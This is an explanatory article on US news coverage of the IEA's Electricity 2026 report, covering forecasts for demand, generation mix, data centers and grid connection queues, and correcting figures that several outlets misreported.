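# How US Media and Political Groups Received the IEA's Electricity 2026 Report

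## What is Electricity 2026, and what does it forecast?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that publishes energy data, forecasts and policy advice. On 6 February 2026 it released *Electricity 2026*, the newest edition of its annual report on the world's power systems, with more than 200 pages on demand, supply, carbon dioxide emissions, grids, prices and outages. US news outlets and policy groups drew quite different stories from it. Some wrote about data centers, others about grids that cannot keep up or how state climate policy affects household bills. Several of these stories depend on exactly what the IEA forecast and how it counted.

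Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, founded the agency in 1974, according to S&P Global. Its entry rules still reflect its origins in oil security. A candidate must belong to the OECD and hold oil stocks worth 90 days of net imports, according to the IEA's *Membership* page. The agency has 32 members, including the United States, and a group of more loosely affiliated association countries that includes China and India. The IEA attributes *Electricity 2026* to its own secretariat and not necessarily to any member government, so membership does not imply endorsement.

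Electricity 2026 forecasts five years ahead, to 2030, while earlier editions covered three years. Its averages therefore cover a longer period than those in the 2025 edition, so the two sets cannot be compared directly.

### Units and terms

A kilowatt (kW) measures power, the rate at which a house draws electricity. Drawing one kilowatt for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of energy. An average US household uses about 10,500 kWh a year, according to *Energy use in homes* from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics office. Spread evenly over 8,760 hours, that is a draw of about 1.2 kW. On a hot evening, with the air conditioner, oven and dryer running, the same house might draw 8 kW or more. The utility needs plants and wires ready for that hour, even if they sit half idle for most of the year.

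The IEA uses larger units. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, enough for about 95,000 such households for a year. A gigawatt (GW) is a million kilowatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A plant running at one gigawatt all year would produce 8.76 TWh, while a solar farm with the same maximum output would produce far less because it generates nothing at night. Converting gigawatts into terawatt-hours therefore requires knowing how many hours the equipment runs.

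US households paid an average retail price of about 17 cents per kWh in 2025, according to the IEA, while generators sold power to utilities and other suppliers at a wholesale price of about 5 cents. Network charges for high-voltage transmission lines and local distribution wires make up much of the difference, and taxes and fees add to it. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, splits average US electricity costs into 58% for generation, 13% for transmission and 29% for distribution. On a monthly bill of $150, that would be about $87, $20 and $43. The $87 for generation is roughly double what the same electricity would cost at the average wholesale price, partly because customers also pay to keep spare plants available and, in many states, to pay off plants that their utility owns.

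Suppose a developer wants to build a solar farm near this household, or a technology company wants to build a data center. Each must apply to the grid operator, which studies whether the lines can carry the extra power and what upgrades that would take. The project waits in the connection queue until the operator gives permission.

Two kinds of state policy often come up in the US argument about bills. A renewable portfolio standard requires utilities to get a set share of the electricity they sell from renewable sources. A 40% share (an invented figure) would cover 4,200 of the household's 10,500 kWh. Under cap and trade, the state limits total emissions by issuing a fixed number of permits, which companies must hold to emit and can trade. If a permit for one ton of carbon dioxide costs $20 and a gas plant emits 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour (1,000 kWh), the plant's costs rise by $8 per megawatt-hour,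 or 0.8 cents per kWh. A household that paid this increase on all its electricity would pay $84 more a year. The real effect depends on how often gas plants set the wholesale price and whether the state returns the permit money to customers.

### Demand

World electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025, after growing by 4.4% in 2024, when heat waves increased the use of air conditioning. The IEA forecasts average growth of 3.6% a year for 2026-2030, driven by industry, electric vehicles, air conditioning and data centers. Consumption would rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. At the launch, Keisuke Sadamori, the agency's director of energy markets and security, compared the increase to adding more than two European Unions (IEA, *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, 2026). The comparison is accurate, since the increase is about 5,400 TWh and the EU uses about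 2,500 TWh a year.

The IEA's executive summary, *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, forecasts that annual demand growth over the next five years will be 50% higher than in the past decade. The 50% refers to the amount of demand added each year, which rises from about 700 TWh to about 1,100 TWh. The percentage growth rate rises from 2.8% to 3.6%, an increase of less than a third, so applying the 50% to the growth rate overstates the acceleration.

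The IEA calls this development the "Age of Electricity", a term that mostly describes growth and refers to a period in which electricity use grows at least 2.5 times as fast as total energy use. The demand chapter, *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, forecasts that electricity's share of final users' energy consumption will rise from 21% in 2025 to 24% in 2030. Users would still get about three quarters of their energy in other forms, chiefly fuels they burn directly.

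Nearly 80% of the extra demand comes from emerging economies, and close to 50% from China alone. China adds about 2,600 TWh even though its demand growth slows to 4.9% a year, from an average of 6.5% over the previous decade. India's demand grows faster, at 6.4% a year, but from a much smaller base, and adds about 570 TWh. Advanced economies contribute about a fifth of the increase, up from about 5% of global growth over the past decade. Their demand had been flat for 15 years.

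The IEA forecasts that US electricity demand will grow by nearly 2% a year (1.9% in its summary tables), from 4,231 TWh to 4,657 TWh. Data centers account for about half of the increase. The additional 426 TWh equals the yearly use of 40 million average US households, but is only about 8% of the global increase. The forecast growth rate is more than double that of the past decade, but slightly below the 2.1% of 2025 and well below the 2.8% of 2024.

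### Supply and emissions

The table shows the forecast for generation. The amounts come from the IEA's summary tables, and the shares are calculated from those amounts.

| Source | 2025 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Average growth per year | Share in 2025 | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables | 10,734 | 16,059 | 8.4% | 34% | 42% |
| Coal | 10,760 | 10,284 | −0.9% | 34% | 27% |
| Gas | 6,805 | 7,731 | 2.6% | 21% | 20% |
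| Nuclear | 2,850 | 3,279 | 2.8% | 9% | 9% |
| Oil, waste and other | 852 | 521 | −9.4% | 3% | 1% |
| Total | 32,001 | 37,875 | 3.4% | 100% | 100% |

(Generation exceeds demand because power plants use some electricity themselves and the lines lose some on the way.)

In the Electricity 2026 forecast, renewables and nuclear together rise from about 42% of generation to about 50%. Renewables account for all of that gain, and solar power accounts for more than half of the growth in renewables. Nuclear output reaches new records but grows only about as fast as total generation, so its share barely changes. Gas generation grows 2.6% a year, nearly twice the pace of the past five years. The IEA attributes this growth mainly to rising US demand and to Middle Eastern countries replacing oil with gas in their power plants. Gas's share still falls slightly because total generation grows faster.

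Coal-fired output declines slightly, to about its 2021 level. Emissions from power generation stay roughly flat, at 13,886 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025 and 13,644 million in 2030, because the world generates about 18% more electricity but emits about 17% less carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

The IEA writes that renewables are overtaking coal, and that coal will remain the "single largest fuel source for power generation" in 2030. The table also shows how both statements can be true. The first statement refers to all renewables combined, including hydropower, wind, solar and bioenergy. Together they generated 26 TWh less than coal in 2025, a gap of about 0.2%, and are forecast to generate over 50% more than coal in 2030. The second statement compares individual sources. Solar, by then the largest renewable source, is forecast to provide about 15% of world generation in 2030,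 against 27% for coal. Solar and wind combined also come to 27%, almost the same as coal.

Someone can quote the IEA accurately using only one of these statements, but which one they choose strongly affects readers' impressions. Comparing fossil fuels with renewables gives a third picture, in which coal and gas together would still generate about 48% of the world's electricity in 2030, more than the 42% from renewables.

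Electricity 2026 forecasts that the US generation mix will change differently from the world's. Gas-fired output will grow by about 3% a year and solar by 10%, while coal will fall by about 6% a year. Coal output rose 13% in 2025, when gas became more expensive and planned plant closures slowed. Renewables will reach 29% of US generation in 2030, well below the global share.

### Assumptions and reliability

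The IEA states many of its assumptions, but scatters them through the chapters and the notes under charts. It takes its economic growth assumptions from the International Monetary Fund, and its figures for 2025 are preliminary. It assumes a moderate recovery of European industry, which had not happened by the end of 2025. It also changed its definition of demand to exclude the electricity that the power sector itself consumes, and warns that past figures therefore differ from those in earlier editions. For example, US demand growth in 2024 was 2% in the previous edition and is 2.8% in this one, though ordinary data revisions account for some of the difference.

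Coal is the largest stated uncertainty in the US forecast. Projections of coal plant closures in 2025 fell from 15 GW to 6.2 GW, and by November owners had retired less than 1 GW, after the federal government moved to delay closures. The IEA says the decline it forecasts in coal-fired output depends on retirements, and that it may have to revise the forecast. Coal-fired output in the Americas, most of it from the US, falls by 265 TWh in the forecast, compared with a net global fall of 476 TWh, so keeping US plants open would remove a good part of the global decline.

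The US renewables forecast also depends on policy. The agency expects almost 250 GW of new capacity in 2026-2030. It had cut its forecast by almost half after Congress and the Trump administration phased out tax credits and changed other rules in 2025.

*Electricity 2026* is therefore a conditional forecast, but it still states what the IEA expects to happen, and events can prove it wrong. The agency's better-known *World Energy Outlook* instead lays out several scenarios, each showing what would follow from a given set of policies. In its *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026), the agency insists that none of them "should be regarded as a forecast". *Electricity 2026* has only one path, and its summary tables give a single 2030 value for each region with no range, which makes the numbers look more certain than they are. If world demand grew by 3.1% a year instead of 3.6%, consumption in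 2030 would be about 750 TWh lower, a difference considerably larger than the entire increase forecast for the United States.

A miss of that size is quite possible. The summary of the 2025 edition, the IEA's *Strong growth in electricity demand is heralding a new Age of Electricity*, forecast that world demand would grow by close to 4% a year in 2025-2027. In mid-2025, the IEA's *Global electricity demand on course to expand robustly in 2025 and 2026* (2025) lowered the figure for 2025 to 3.3%, and the outcome was 3%. One weak year does not prove the three-year forecast wrong, and mild weather explains part of the shortfall. The US forecast was closer, at 2% against an outcome of 2.1%. The 2025 edition also forecast that renewables would overtake coal in 2025, but they fell just short, according to preliminary data.

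In February, the IEA expected cheaper liquefied natural gas (LNG) to support gas-fired generation in China and India. Within weeks, war in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and temporarily took nearly 20% of the world's LNG supply off the market. The IEA's July update, *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), kept forecast demand growth at 3.6% for 2026 and raised it to 3.8% for 2027, with the US still close to 2%. The agency now expected renewables to pass coal during 2026.

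The supply forecasts held up less well. The agency expected gas-fired output to stay flat in 2026 and emissions to rise by 1%, as some Asian and European countries went back to coal. Gas-fired output would then have to grow by about 3.2% a year from 2027 to reach the level forecast for 2030. The agency also raised its estimate of world electricity consumption in 2025 from the 28,200 TWh given in February to 28,600 TWh, a revision nearly as large as the increase forecast for the United States by 2030.

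## What did news outlets take from the report?

When the IEA released *Electricity 2026*, journalists had two short documents to work from, a press release and an executive summary. The press release led with world demand and the energy sources that would meet it. It listed data centers among several causes of growth but gave no figure for their share in the United States. The best-known US story about the report came from the forecast that data centers will drive around half of US demand growth. That forecast appears only in the executive summary, midway through a paragraph on advanced economies, so journalists who relied on the press release alone would have missed it.

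### Leads, omissions and readers

*Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth*, published by the US news site Axios on 6 February, the day of the release, opens with data centers accounting for "a whopping 50%-ish" of growth in US power demand for the rest of the decade. "Dominate" is a strong word for about half. The approximate "50%-ish" suits the report, because the IEA gives the share in four ways: "around half" in the executive summary, "about 50%" in the demand chapter, "almost half" in the US section and "more than half" in the overview of the Americas two pages earlier.

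The rest of the Axios item briefly covers world demand, coal, emissions and the high electricity prices that European industry pays. It leaves out grids, although the IEA gave them a chapter and a good part of its press release, and Electrek and OilPrice made them their main subject. It mentions China only in a comparison of industrial electricity prices and omits that the country accounts for nearly half of world demand growth. Axios wrote the item for its energy newsletter's audience, probably mostly US policy and business readers, for whom a US figure is the most useful. Axios called the report a "choose-your-own-adventure" of statistics, and the other outlets then chose different ones to report.

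Two trade publications followed on 9 February. PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA* (2026), written for the solar industry, gives the US data-center forecast in half a sentence and spends more space on solar power, batteries and connection queues. Coal does not appear in it, although the IEA expects coal to remain the largest single source of electricity in 2030. The headline applies the IEA's phrase "new era" to energy in general, but the agency used it for the return of demand growth in advanced economies.

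The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, publishes the magazine Nuclear News. The magazine's *IEA report describes nuclear growth and need for grid flexibility* (2026) leads with the record output of nuclear plants in 2025 and reprints the executive summary's whole paragraph on nuclear power. That paragraph covers the whole world, and the outlook for the US is much weaker. In its US section, the IEA describes nuclear output as essentially flat in 2025 and forecasts growth of 0.3% a year to 2030. Most of that growth would come from two closed reactors, with a combined capacity of about 1.5 GW, that are due to restart by early 2029. Nuclear power's share of the US mix would shrink because total US demand is growing by nearly 2% a year. Nuclear News left out the US nuclear outlook, the US data-center share, and the forecasts for coal and gas. Of the four outlets, only Nuclear News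 mentioned household electricity prices. It also covered the report's material on blackouts and sabotage.

The last of the four is Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (10 February 2026). Semafor is a US news site, and the item appeared in a twice-weekly energy newsletter whose readers are probably much like those of Axios. It leads with the global forecast that demand will surge while emissions stay roughly flat, thanks to renewables. The US data-center figure comes later, as an aside in a sentence about coal plants.

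| Outlet | Lead | Likely readers | US data-center share | "Age of Electricity" | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, 6 February | Data centers as half of US growth | US policy and business | In the first sentence | Not used | Grids, China's share of demand growth |
| PV Tech, 9 February | Fast demand growth | Solar industry | Mid-article | Attributed to the IEA | Coal, emissions |
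| Nuclear News, 9 February | Record nuclear output | Nuclear professionals | Absent | Not used | Coal, gas-fired power, the US nuclear forecast |
| Semafor, 10 February | Surging demand, flat emissions | Policy and business | As an aside | In quotation marks | Growth of gas-fired power, China's share of demand growth |

Axios and Semafor also each reported a different one of the IEA's two statements about coal. Axios reported that coal remains the largest single source of electricity in 2030, while Semafor reported that green generation is overtaking coal. Both are accurate, because the first compares coal with each other source and the second compares it with all renewables together, but someone who read only one of the two items would miss the other comparison.

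### "Age of Electricity"

The IEA had been using the phrase "Age of Electricity" for more than a year. Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, introduced it in October 2024 with that year's *World Energy Outlook*, the agency's scenario report. Birol said that after an Age of Coal and an Age of Oil, the world was "moving at speed into the Age of Electricity", which would increasingly run on clean sources. Axios' *Get ready for the "age of electricity"* quoted him at the time, put the phrase in quotation marks in its headline and named the IEA in its first sentence.

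The agency has since been vague about when this age begins. In the 2025 edition of its electricity report, it wrote that strong demand was "heralding" the age. In February 2026, it wrote in the title of the demand chapter that the age "has arrived". In April it wrote that the world "has entered" the age, and in July it described the age's "dawn".

The ratio cited with the phrase has also varied. In 2024, Axios reported from the outlook that electricity demand would grow six times as fast as total energy use between 2023 and 2035. *Electricity 2026* forecasts that it will grow at least 2.5 times as fast through 2030. The two figures cover different periods, and the first comes from a scenario, so the second is not simply a downward revision. But in 2025 electricity demand rose 3% and total energy demand rose 1.3%, a ratio of about 2.3, and the IEA still treated the year as confirmation. The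 phrase works better as a slogan for a trend than as a category with a threshold. Birol's version also made a claim about clean supply, whereas the IEA's February release applied the phrase only to demand and forecast growth in gas-fired power as well.

Two of the four February articles used the phrase "Age of Electricity," and both attributed it to the IEA. PV Tech did so more clearly, writing of what the IEA "has dubbed" the Age of Electricity. Semafor put the phrase in quotation marks and named the IEA at the end of the same sentence. Axios and Nuclear News did not use the phrase, though Axios had used it in a headline in 2024.

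### What the articles got wrong about supply

Most of the numbers in the four articles match the report. PV Tech has the most slips, partly because it reported more numbers than Axios or Semafor did.

PV Tech, a solar trade site, writes that renewables and nuclear power will generate 50% of the world's electricity by 2030, "an 8% increase on the proportion today", which makes the growth the IEA forecasts sound much smaller than it is. The proportion today is 42%, so the forecast is a rise of eight percentage points, or 19%. The amount of electricity from these sources rises by 42%, from 13,584 TWh to 19,338 TWh in the IEA's summary tables, because total generation is also growing.

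The same article describes solar power as adding over 600 TWh of "new capacity" a year. Capacity is measured in gigawatts, and the IEA's 600 TWh is the yearly increase in the electricity that solar panels generate. The confusion is easy to miss because both figures were 600 in 2025. According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), its April account of the previous year's energy use, the world added 800 GW of renewable capacity, of which three quarters, or 600 GW, was solar, and solar output rose by 600 TWh. PV Tech also describes China as adding "power capacity" equal to the EU's total consumption, but the IEA's figure is for the electricity Chinese customers will use.

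A third, minor error is PV Tech's statement that renewable and nuclear power will meet the world's demand for energy. The IEA credits renewables, natural gas and nuclear together with meeting the extra demand. PV Tech does list gas among the growing sources a few lines later, and its statement is nearly right arithmetically. In the IEA's tables, renewables and nuclear add 5,754 TWh by 2030, about 98% of the net growth in world generation. Gas adds another 926 TWh, which roughly offsets the decline in coal, oil and other sources. But the statement would be badly wrong for the United States, where the IEA expects gas-fired power to grow more than any other source.

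Nuclear News has a similar but smaller problem. It says that nuclear power and "mainly solar" renewables will together supply half of the world's electricity. Solar accounts for most of the growth in renewables, but in 2030 it would still supply only about 15% of the world's electricity, out of 42% for all renewables. Grouping nuclear with renewables also makes it look as if nuclear contributes equally to the increase, when it contributes about 7%.

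Semafor claimed that US coal use rose in 2025 partly because the Trump administration delayed the closure of coal plants "to meet surging data center demand". In the executive summary, the IEA mentions only a slowdown in closures, supported by federal policy, and gives no motive, but it links the delays to data centers twice in the full report. It writes in the supply chapter that the government has moved to delay closures because electricity consumption is growing strongly, and names data centers as one source of that growth. It again gives strong demand growth as the background in the US section, "in part due to rapid growth in data centres".

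The report partly supports Semafor's claim, but the IEA describes data centers as one part of the demand growth the government responded to, while Semafor presents them as the whole reason for the response. It is also unclear how much of the 13% rise in coal output the delays can explain. Keeping a plant open past its planned closing date prevents a fall in output, but for output to rise, existing plants had to run more. Higher gas prices and growing demand explain that better than the postponed closures do. Semafor did add that US coal use should resume its decline if planned closures go ahead, a condition in the IEA's forecast that the other three articles left out.

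### Half of US growth, 4% of the world's

PV Tech also reported that world data-center demand would "more than double" in 2025-2030 compared with the previous five years, from 206 TWh to over 460 TWh. Neither figure appears in the text of the demand chapter. They most likely come from the IEA's chart *Global electricity total demand growth by sector and end-use, 2015-2030* (2026), which shows how much demand each sector adds in each five-year period. The IEA's later analysis *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* supports that reading, as it puts data-center use at 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030, an increase of 465 TWh.

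The 206 and 460 are therefore almost certainly increases in consumption, the first for 2020-2025 and the second for 2025-2030. PV Tech's comparison of two periods suggests this, but most readers would take the numbers as total consumption. That would mean data centers will use less electricity in 2030 than they did in 2025. The mistake is hard to notice because total consumption also roughly doubles, so "more than double" sounds right either way.

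These figures also help reconcile Axios' "around half", which is a share of the US total, with the IEA's emphasis on China and other emerging economies, which is about the global total. The table uses the amounts in *Electricity 2026* and treats "around half" as exactly half.

| | Demand in 2025 (TWh) | Demand in 2030 (TWh) | Increase (TWh) | Share of world increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 28,200 | 33,600 | 5,400 | 100% |
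| United States | 4,231 | 4,657 | 426 | 8% |
| US data centers | – | – | about 213 | about 4% |

The result changes little with different inputs. World demand growing 3.6% a year from the IEA's revised 2025 figure of 28,600 TWh adds about 5,500 TWh in five years. US demand growing a full 2% a year from 4,231 TWh adds about 440 TWh. Data centers account for half of that, or 220 TWh, which is still 4% of world growth. A US base of 4,300 TWh gives the same share. If data centers account for 45% or 55% of US growth instead of half, their share of world growth is about 3.6% or 4.3%.

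Data centers worldwide would add 465 TWh, close to 9% of the global increase in electricity demand. By these figures, nearly half of the growth in data-center consumption would be in the United States.

The US share is so high partly because other US demand grows slowly. Without the data centers' 213 TWh, US demand would grow by about 1% a year, close to the average of the past decade. Data centers account for most of the difference between the old pace and the new one, so Axios was right to present them as a big reason for the doubling. To reach the same share in China, where demand rises by about 2,600 TWh, data centers would have to add 1,300 TWh, which is more than all the world's data centers are expected to use in 2030.

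Nuclear News made data centers look more important globally than the IEA did. It reported that "some of the most dynamic segments of global economies", such as artificial intelligence and data centers, were driving the growth in consumption, and that the IEA also cited electric vehicles, air conditioning and industry. The report's abstract instead starts with the electrification of industry, transport and buildings, then adds that growing consumption is "also" coming from the dynamic segments.

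The IEA had published nearly the same forecast for US data centers before *Electricity 2026*, in an April 2025 study called *Energy and AI*. S&P Global reported then that data centers would drive almost half of US electricity demand growth to 2030. The same study put data centers at less than 10% of growth worldwide, according to *IEA Report*, a summary by ERRA, an association of energy regulators. Semafor's *US data centers to drive electricity demand to record levels* (2025), published that July, already described data centers as the main driver of US growth and said they were helping to push power companies from gas back to coal.

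Axios's earlier coverage had a different emphasis. In October 2024, it praised the IEA for putting the data-center boom in context and stressed that data centers were a small part of the growth in world demand across the agency's whole range of estimates. That is consistent with the February 2026 headline. The later item mentions that emerging economies lead global growth but doesn't give data centers' share of it, so readers could not connect the two points.

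### The same "half" in April

*Global Energy Review 2026*, which the IEA published on 20 April, found that data centers "made up half of all growth in electricity use" in the United States in 2025. This estimate is easy to confuse with the similar February forecast, but it covers a single year that had already ended, while the forecast covers the total increase over five years.

The April estimate makes the forecast more believable without confirming it. US demand grew by 2.1% in 2025, or about 87 TWh, so data centers added roughly 43 TWh. The forecast increase of about 213 TWh over five years also works out at roughly 43 TWh a year. What the IEA expects of US data centers is, in effect, five more years like 2025. (Both figures use a rounded half, so the match is less exact than it looks.)

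Data centers' share of growth in any one year also depends on the weather. A cold winter raised heating demand in 2025. If a mild year had kept total growth to 60 TWh, the same 43 TWh from data centers would have made up about 70% of it. A five-year average smooths out much of this variation, so February's figure is the better guide to the trend, provided the forecast holds.

Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (Razzouk, 2026), published the same day as the review, led with the 3% rise in world consumption and quoted the US half further down. The headline features electric vehicles and data centers, whose demand grew by 38% and 17%, but the article explains that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings remained the main drivers. These larger categories added more demand even though they grew more slowly.

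Fortune's article of the same day, *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year came...* (Bove, 2026), opens with the IEA's estimate and goes on to discuss public hostility to data centers. Bove correctly distinguishes the 2025 estimate from the forecast that data centers will continue to account for half of US demand growth to 2030. But Bove also writes that data centers accounted for 17% of electricity demand growth worldwide, when 17% is the rate at which data centers' own consumption grew. That growth added about 70 TWh, bringing their consumption to 485 TWh in 2025. World demand grew by about 800 TWh, as Mining Weekly (2026) reported from the review, so data centers' share of the growth was about 9%, roughly half of what Fortune printed. US data centers alone contributed around 5%.

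Fortune also confused energy with electricity. It reported that US "energy demand" grew 2% in 2025, down from 2.8% in 2024, and called this the second-highest rate since 2000 outside recoveries from recession. The 2% and 2.8% are growth rates for electricity, but the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) shows that the ranking is for total energy demand, which includes fuel burned in cars, boilers and factories.

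ZeroHedge, a US financial blog, followed on 21 April with *Data Centers Drove Half Of All Growth In US Electricity Use* (2026), under its house pseudonym, Tyler Durden. The headline gives the US estimate and correctly places it in 2025. Most of the text is about the world, and it ends by reproducing the IEA's key findings almost word for word. These include the finding that data centers contributed "only" a small share of global growth and the phrase "Age of Electricity", which neither Bloomberg nor Fortune used. The article exaggerates the gap between electricity and energy growth, calling 3% "nearly triple" 1.3%.

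The three April stories, which covered a different IEA publication, followed the same pattern as February's. Bloomberg led with the world and put the US further down, while Fortune and ZeroHedge based their headlines on the US half. These stories don't count as reception of *Electricity 2026*, though anyone searching for the IEA and data centers will find them alongside the February coverage.

### The July update

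The IEA's July update kept its forecast for US electricity demand growth in 2026 close to 2% and named data centers, air conditioning and industry as the leading causes. The summary lists data centers first but gives no percentage for them. The accompanying release, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), also puts growth close to 2% in the European Union, compared with 5.5% in China and 7% in India. It forecasts world demand of 30,700 TWh in 2027.

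On those figures, the world adds about 1,030 TWh in 2026 and the United States about 85 TWh, again 8% of the total. The US half for 2026-2030 still comes from February's forecast. In its analysis of AI and energy, the IEA identifies risks to that forecast. Shortages of chips, electrical equipment and grid connections have made very fast growth before 2030 less likely, even though investment is booming. Technology companies can no longer pay for all the construction themselves, so its pace also depends on whether investors keep expecting good returns. The agency wants companies to disclose more about their electricity use, which would improve the forecasts.

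## Does the report say the grid is not ready?

In its chapter on grids, the IEA calls a lack of grid capacity a "critical bottleneck in many regions", then devotes most of it to ways to connect more projects to existing lines. The words "isn't ready" come from OilPrice, an energy news site, which published *Electricity Demand Is Surging—The Grid Isn't Ready* on 10 February. Electrek, a US site about electric vehicles and green energy, ran a similar headline, *IEA: Electricity demand is rising fast, and grids can’t keep up*. Both articles cite the IEA's global figures, which are that more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting in connection queues and that annual grid investment must rise by about 50% by 2030.

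### The headlines and the articles

Electrek's article is less alarming than its headline. It reports the 2,500 GW backlog, then gives the "good news" that better use of existing lines could allow up to 1,600 GW of those projects to connect. The IEA's press release had already paired these two figures, and it also gave only the top of the full report's range of 1,200-1,600 GW.

Two of Electrek's claims go further than the IEA does. Electrek writes that, according to the report, the grid has replaced generation as the main bottleneck, but the IEA does not rank the two. Electrek also writes that demand will grow "far quicker than grid expansion in many regions". The IEA compares investment in grids with investment in power plants, but gives no growth rate for grids to compare with the 3.6% for demand. On 9 February, the Indian business site Bizz Buzz repeated the second claim in *Global Power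 Demand Anticipated to Rise Sharply by 2030, Highlighting Infrastructure Needs* (2026), writing that demand would grow "important quicker than grid expansion", which looks like Electrek's sentence with a few synonyms swapped in.

OilPrice put three summary points above its story, which the investment blog post *Grid/Power Generation* (2026) reproduces. The points include the backlog and the investment figure but no remedy. They also include warnings, which OilPrice attributes to the energy research firm BloombergNEF and the bank Goldman Sachs, that grid constraints could cause power shortages and weaken the US position in AI. These warnings add a US angle that the IEA figures lack.

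The story also opens with the false claim that world electricity demand is growing at its fastest pace in 15 years. By its own numbers, growth slowed from 4.4% in 2024 to 3% in 2025. The 15-year figure probably comes from the report's executive summary, where it refers to how long demand stagnated in advanced economies.

Oil & Gas 360's *Electricity demand is surging* (2026) republishes an OilPrice story, keeping its headline and opening and crediting OilPrice. It is unclear whether ZeroHedge also ran the story. ZeroHedge's April article on data centers drew on a different IEA publication.

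Warnings of this kind were familiar by February. In November, St. John (2025) had covered another IEA report under almost the same headline, *The world isn't ready for the electricity surge that's coming, IEA warns*. A commentary on Energy Central, a site for the power industry, described "a meaningful shift in institutional tone" in *Electricity 2026* because the IEA now named grids as the central constraint. But the agency had done much the same in an earlier release, *Lack of ambition and attention risks making electricity grids the weak link*, which contrasted the 5 to 15 years needed for new grid infrastructure with the 1 to 5 years for renewables. *Electricity 2026* repeats those numbers and adds a much more detailed account of how to get around the wait, which the Energy Central commentary also noted.

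### What the 2,500 GW contains

Projects wait in a connection queue while grid operators study what new equipment each project would need and assign its cost, according to Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025), a database from a US government laboratory. A queue can grow because the lines are full, because engineers are slow to finish studies, or because applying is so cheap that developers request connections for projects they may never build.

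The IEA counts at least 1,700 GW of renewable projects, more than 600 GW of battery storage and at least 150 GW of data centers. Those minimums add up to 2,450 GW, so renewable generation makes up about 70% of the total. Other large users, such as factories and vehicle charging sites, are also waiting. The IEA does not list gas-fired or nuclear plants in the figure.

Solar farms would add electricity to the grid, data centers would consume it, and batteries would do both at different times. The combined total for these projects measures how much connection work grid operators face, not a shortage of electricity. OilPrice's phrase "power and load projects" does little to make that clear.

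The IEA counts only projects at an "advanced" stage, which include late-stage projects that are highly likely to be completed and projects still under review. It leaves out early applications and projects it considers unlikely. This makes the number more meaningful than a raw count, but "stalled", the IEA's own word, is too strong for some of these projects, because a project under review may be moving at a normal pace.

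Counts of connection requests can be almost useless for forecasting what will be built. German network operators received 9,710 requests to connect large batteries in 2024, totaling about 400 GW, and they warn that many are "phantom" projects, either speculative or duplicates of other requests. Amprion, one of the country's transmission companies, introduced a fee of 50,000 euros per application and reported that developers were no longer pursuing 65% of the battery projects in its queue. Data center developers also submit duplicate requests, asking several utilities for power when they intend to build only once. The IEA estimates from US utilities' data that only about 20% of data center requests lead to a connection in the short to medium term. A consultancy's estimate for Australia is similar, at 8 GW out of 44 GW.

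The world added about 800 GW of renewable capacity in 2025, according to the IEA, so the 1,700 GW backlog is roughly two years of additions. The comparison is loose, since rooftop panels count as additions but mostly skip these queues. Because projects take years to plan, there will always be a sizable list in progress, even on a grid with spare capacity.

Better evidence of strain is curtailment, which is when grid operators order wind and solar farms to cut their output because lines are full. Operators curtailed 15% of wind and solar generation in Chile in 2024, and 8.5% of onshore wind generation in the United Kingdom. China's rate rose above 5% in 2025, according to preliminary data. The IEA's comparison of countries does not include the United States.

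### The investment figure

Grid owners now invest about $400 billion a year worldwide. The IEA says meeting its demand forecast "would require" a 50% increase by 2030, but it does not predict that investors will deliver it. The increase would bring annual investment to $600 billion in 2030. If spending rose in equal steps, the total for 2026-2030 would be $2.6 trillion, or $600 billion more than at today's rate. The IEA gives no separate requirement for the United States.

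Expanding the grid is expensive and slow, and the slowness is harder to fix. Prices for key grid components have nearly doubled in five years, so a bigger budget may not buy proportionately more equipment, and network charges pass much of the cost on to customers. A company can build a data center in 1 to 3 years, but the line to supply it may take 5 to 15. The IEA's recommended remedies are mostly ways to manage until new lines are built.

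### How a full line can take another power plant

The largest remedy is the non-firm connection, a contract that lets the grid operator limit how much of its allotted capacity a plant or customer may use at certain times. In return, the project usually connects sooner and sometimes pays lower fees. A traditional, or firm, connection lets the project use its full capacity at any time, barring unusual congestion. The IEA estimates that non-firm connections could allow 750-900 GW of the projects now waiting to connect.

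In an example with invented numbers, a power line out of a rural area can carry 100 megawatts (MW), or a tenth of a gigawatt. Existing plants send up to 80 MW along it, and a developer wants to add a 40 MW solar farm.

1. For a firm connection, the operator plans for every plant running at full output at once. That is 120 MW, or 20 MW too much, so the solar farm waits for a bigger line.
2. In practice, the existing plants seldom reach full output when the sun is strongest. Suppose the combined output would exceed 100 MW in only 300 hours a year, by an average of 10 MW.
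3. With a non-firm connection, the solar farm connects now and cuts its output in those hours. It loses 300 × 10 = 3,000 megawatt-hours a year.
4. If it otherwise runs at 25% of its maximum on average, it could produce 40 × 8,760 × 0.25 = 87,600 megawatt-hours. The loss is about 3.4%, and it can sell the rest years earlier.

Nothing about the line has changed. The operator has filled space that stood empty for most of the year.

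Current heats a wire, and a hot wire sags toward the ground, so operators traditionally set a fixed limit that is safe even in hot, still weather. With dynamic line rating, they use sensors and weather forecasts to raise the limit when wind or cold air cools the wire. The IEA finds that this typically lets lines carry 20-30% more for around 90% of the year. On the invented line, a 25% gain would raise the limit to 125 MW, enough to carry all 120 MW. If the weather allows this in 200 of the 300 congested hours, the solar farm loses output in only 100 hours, and its annual loss falls to 1,000 megawatt-hours, or about 1.1%.

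But the remaining 10% of the year may include the hours that matter most. Lines can carry less power on hot, windless days, when solar output is often high. This technology suits wind farms better, because the wind that turns the turbines also cools the lines.

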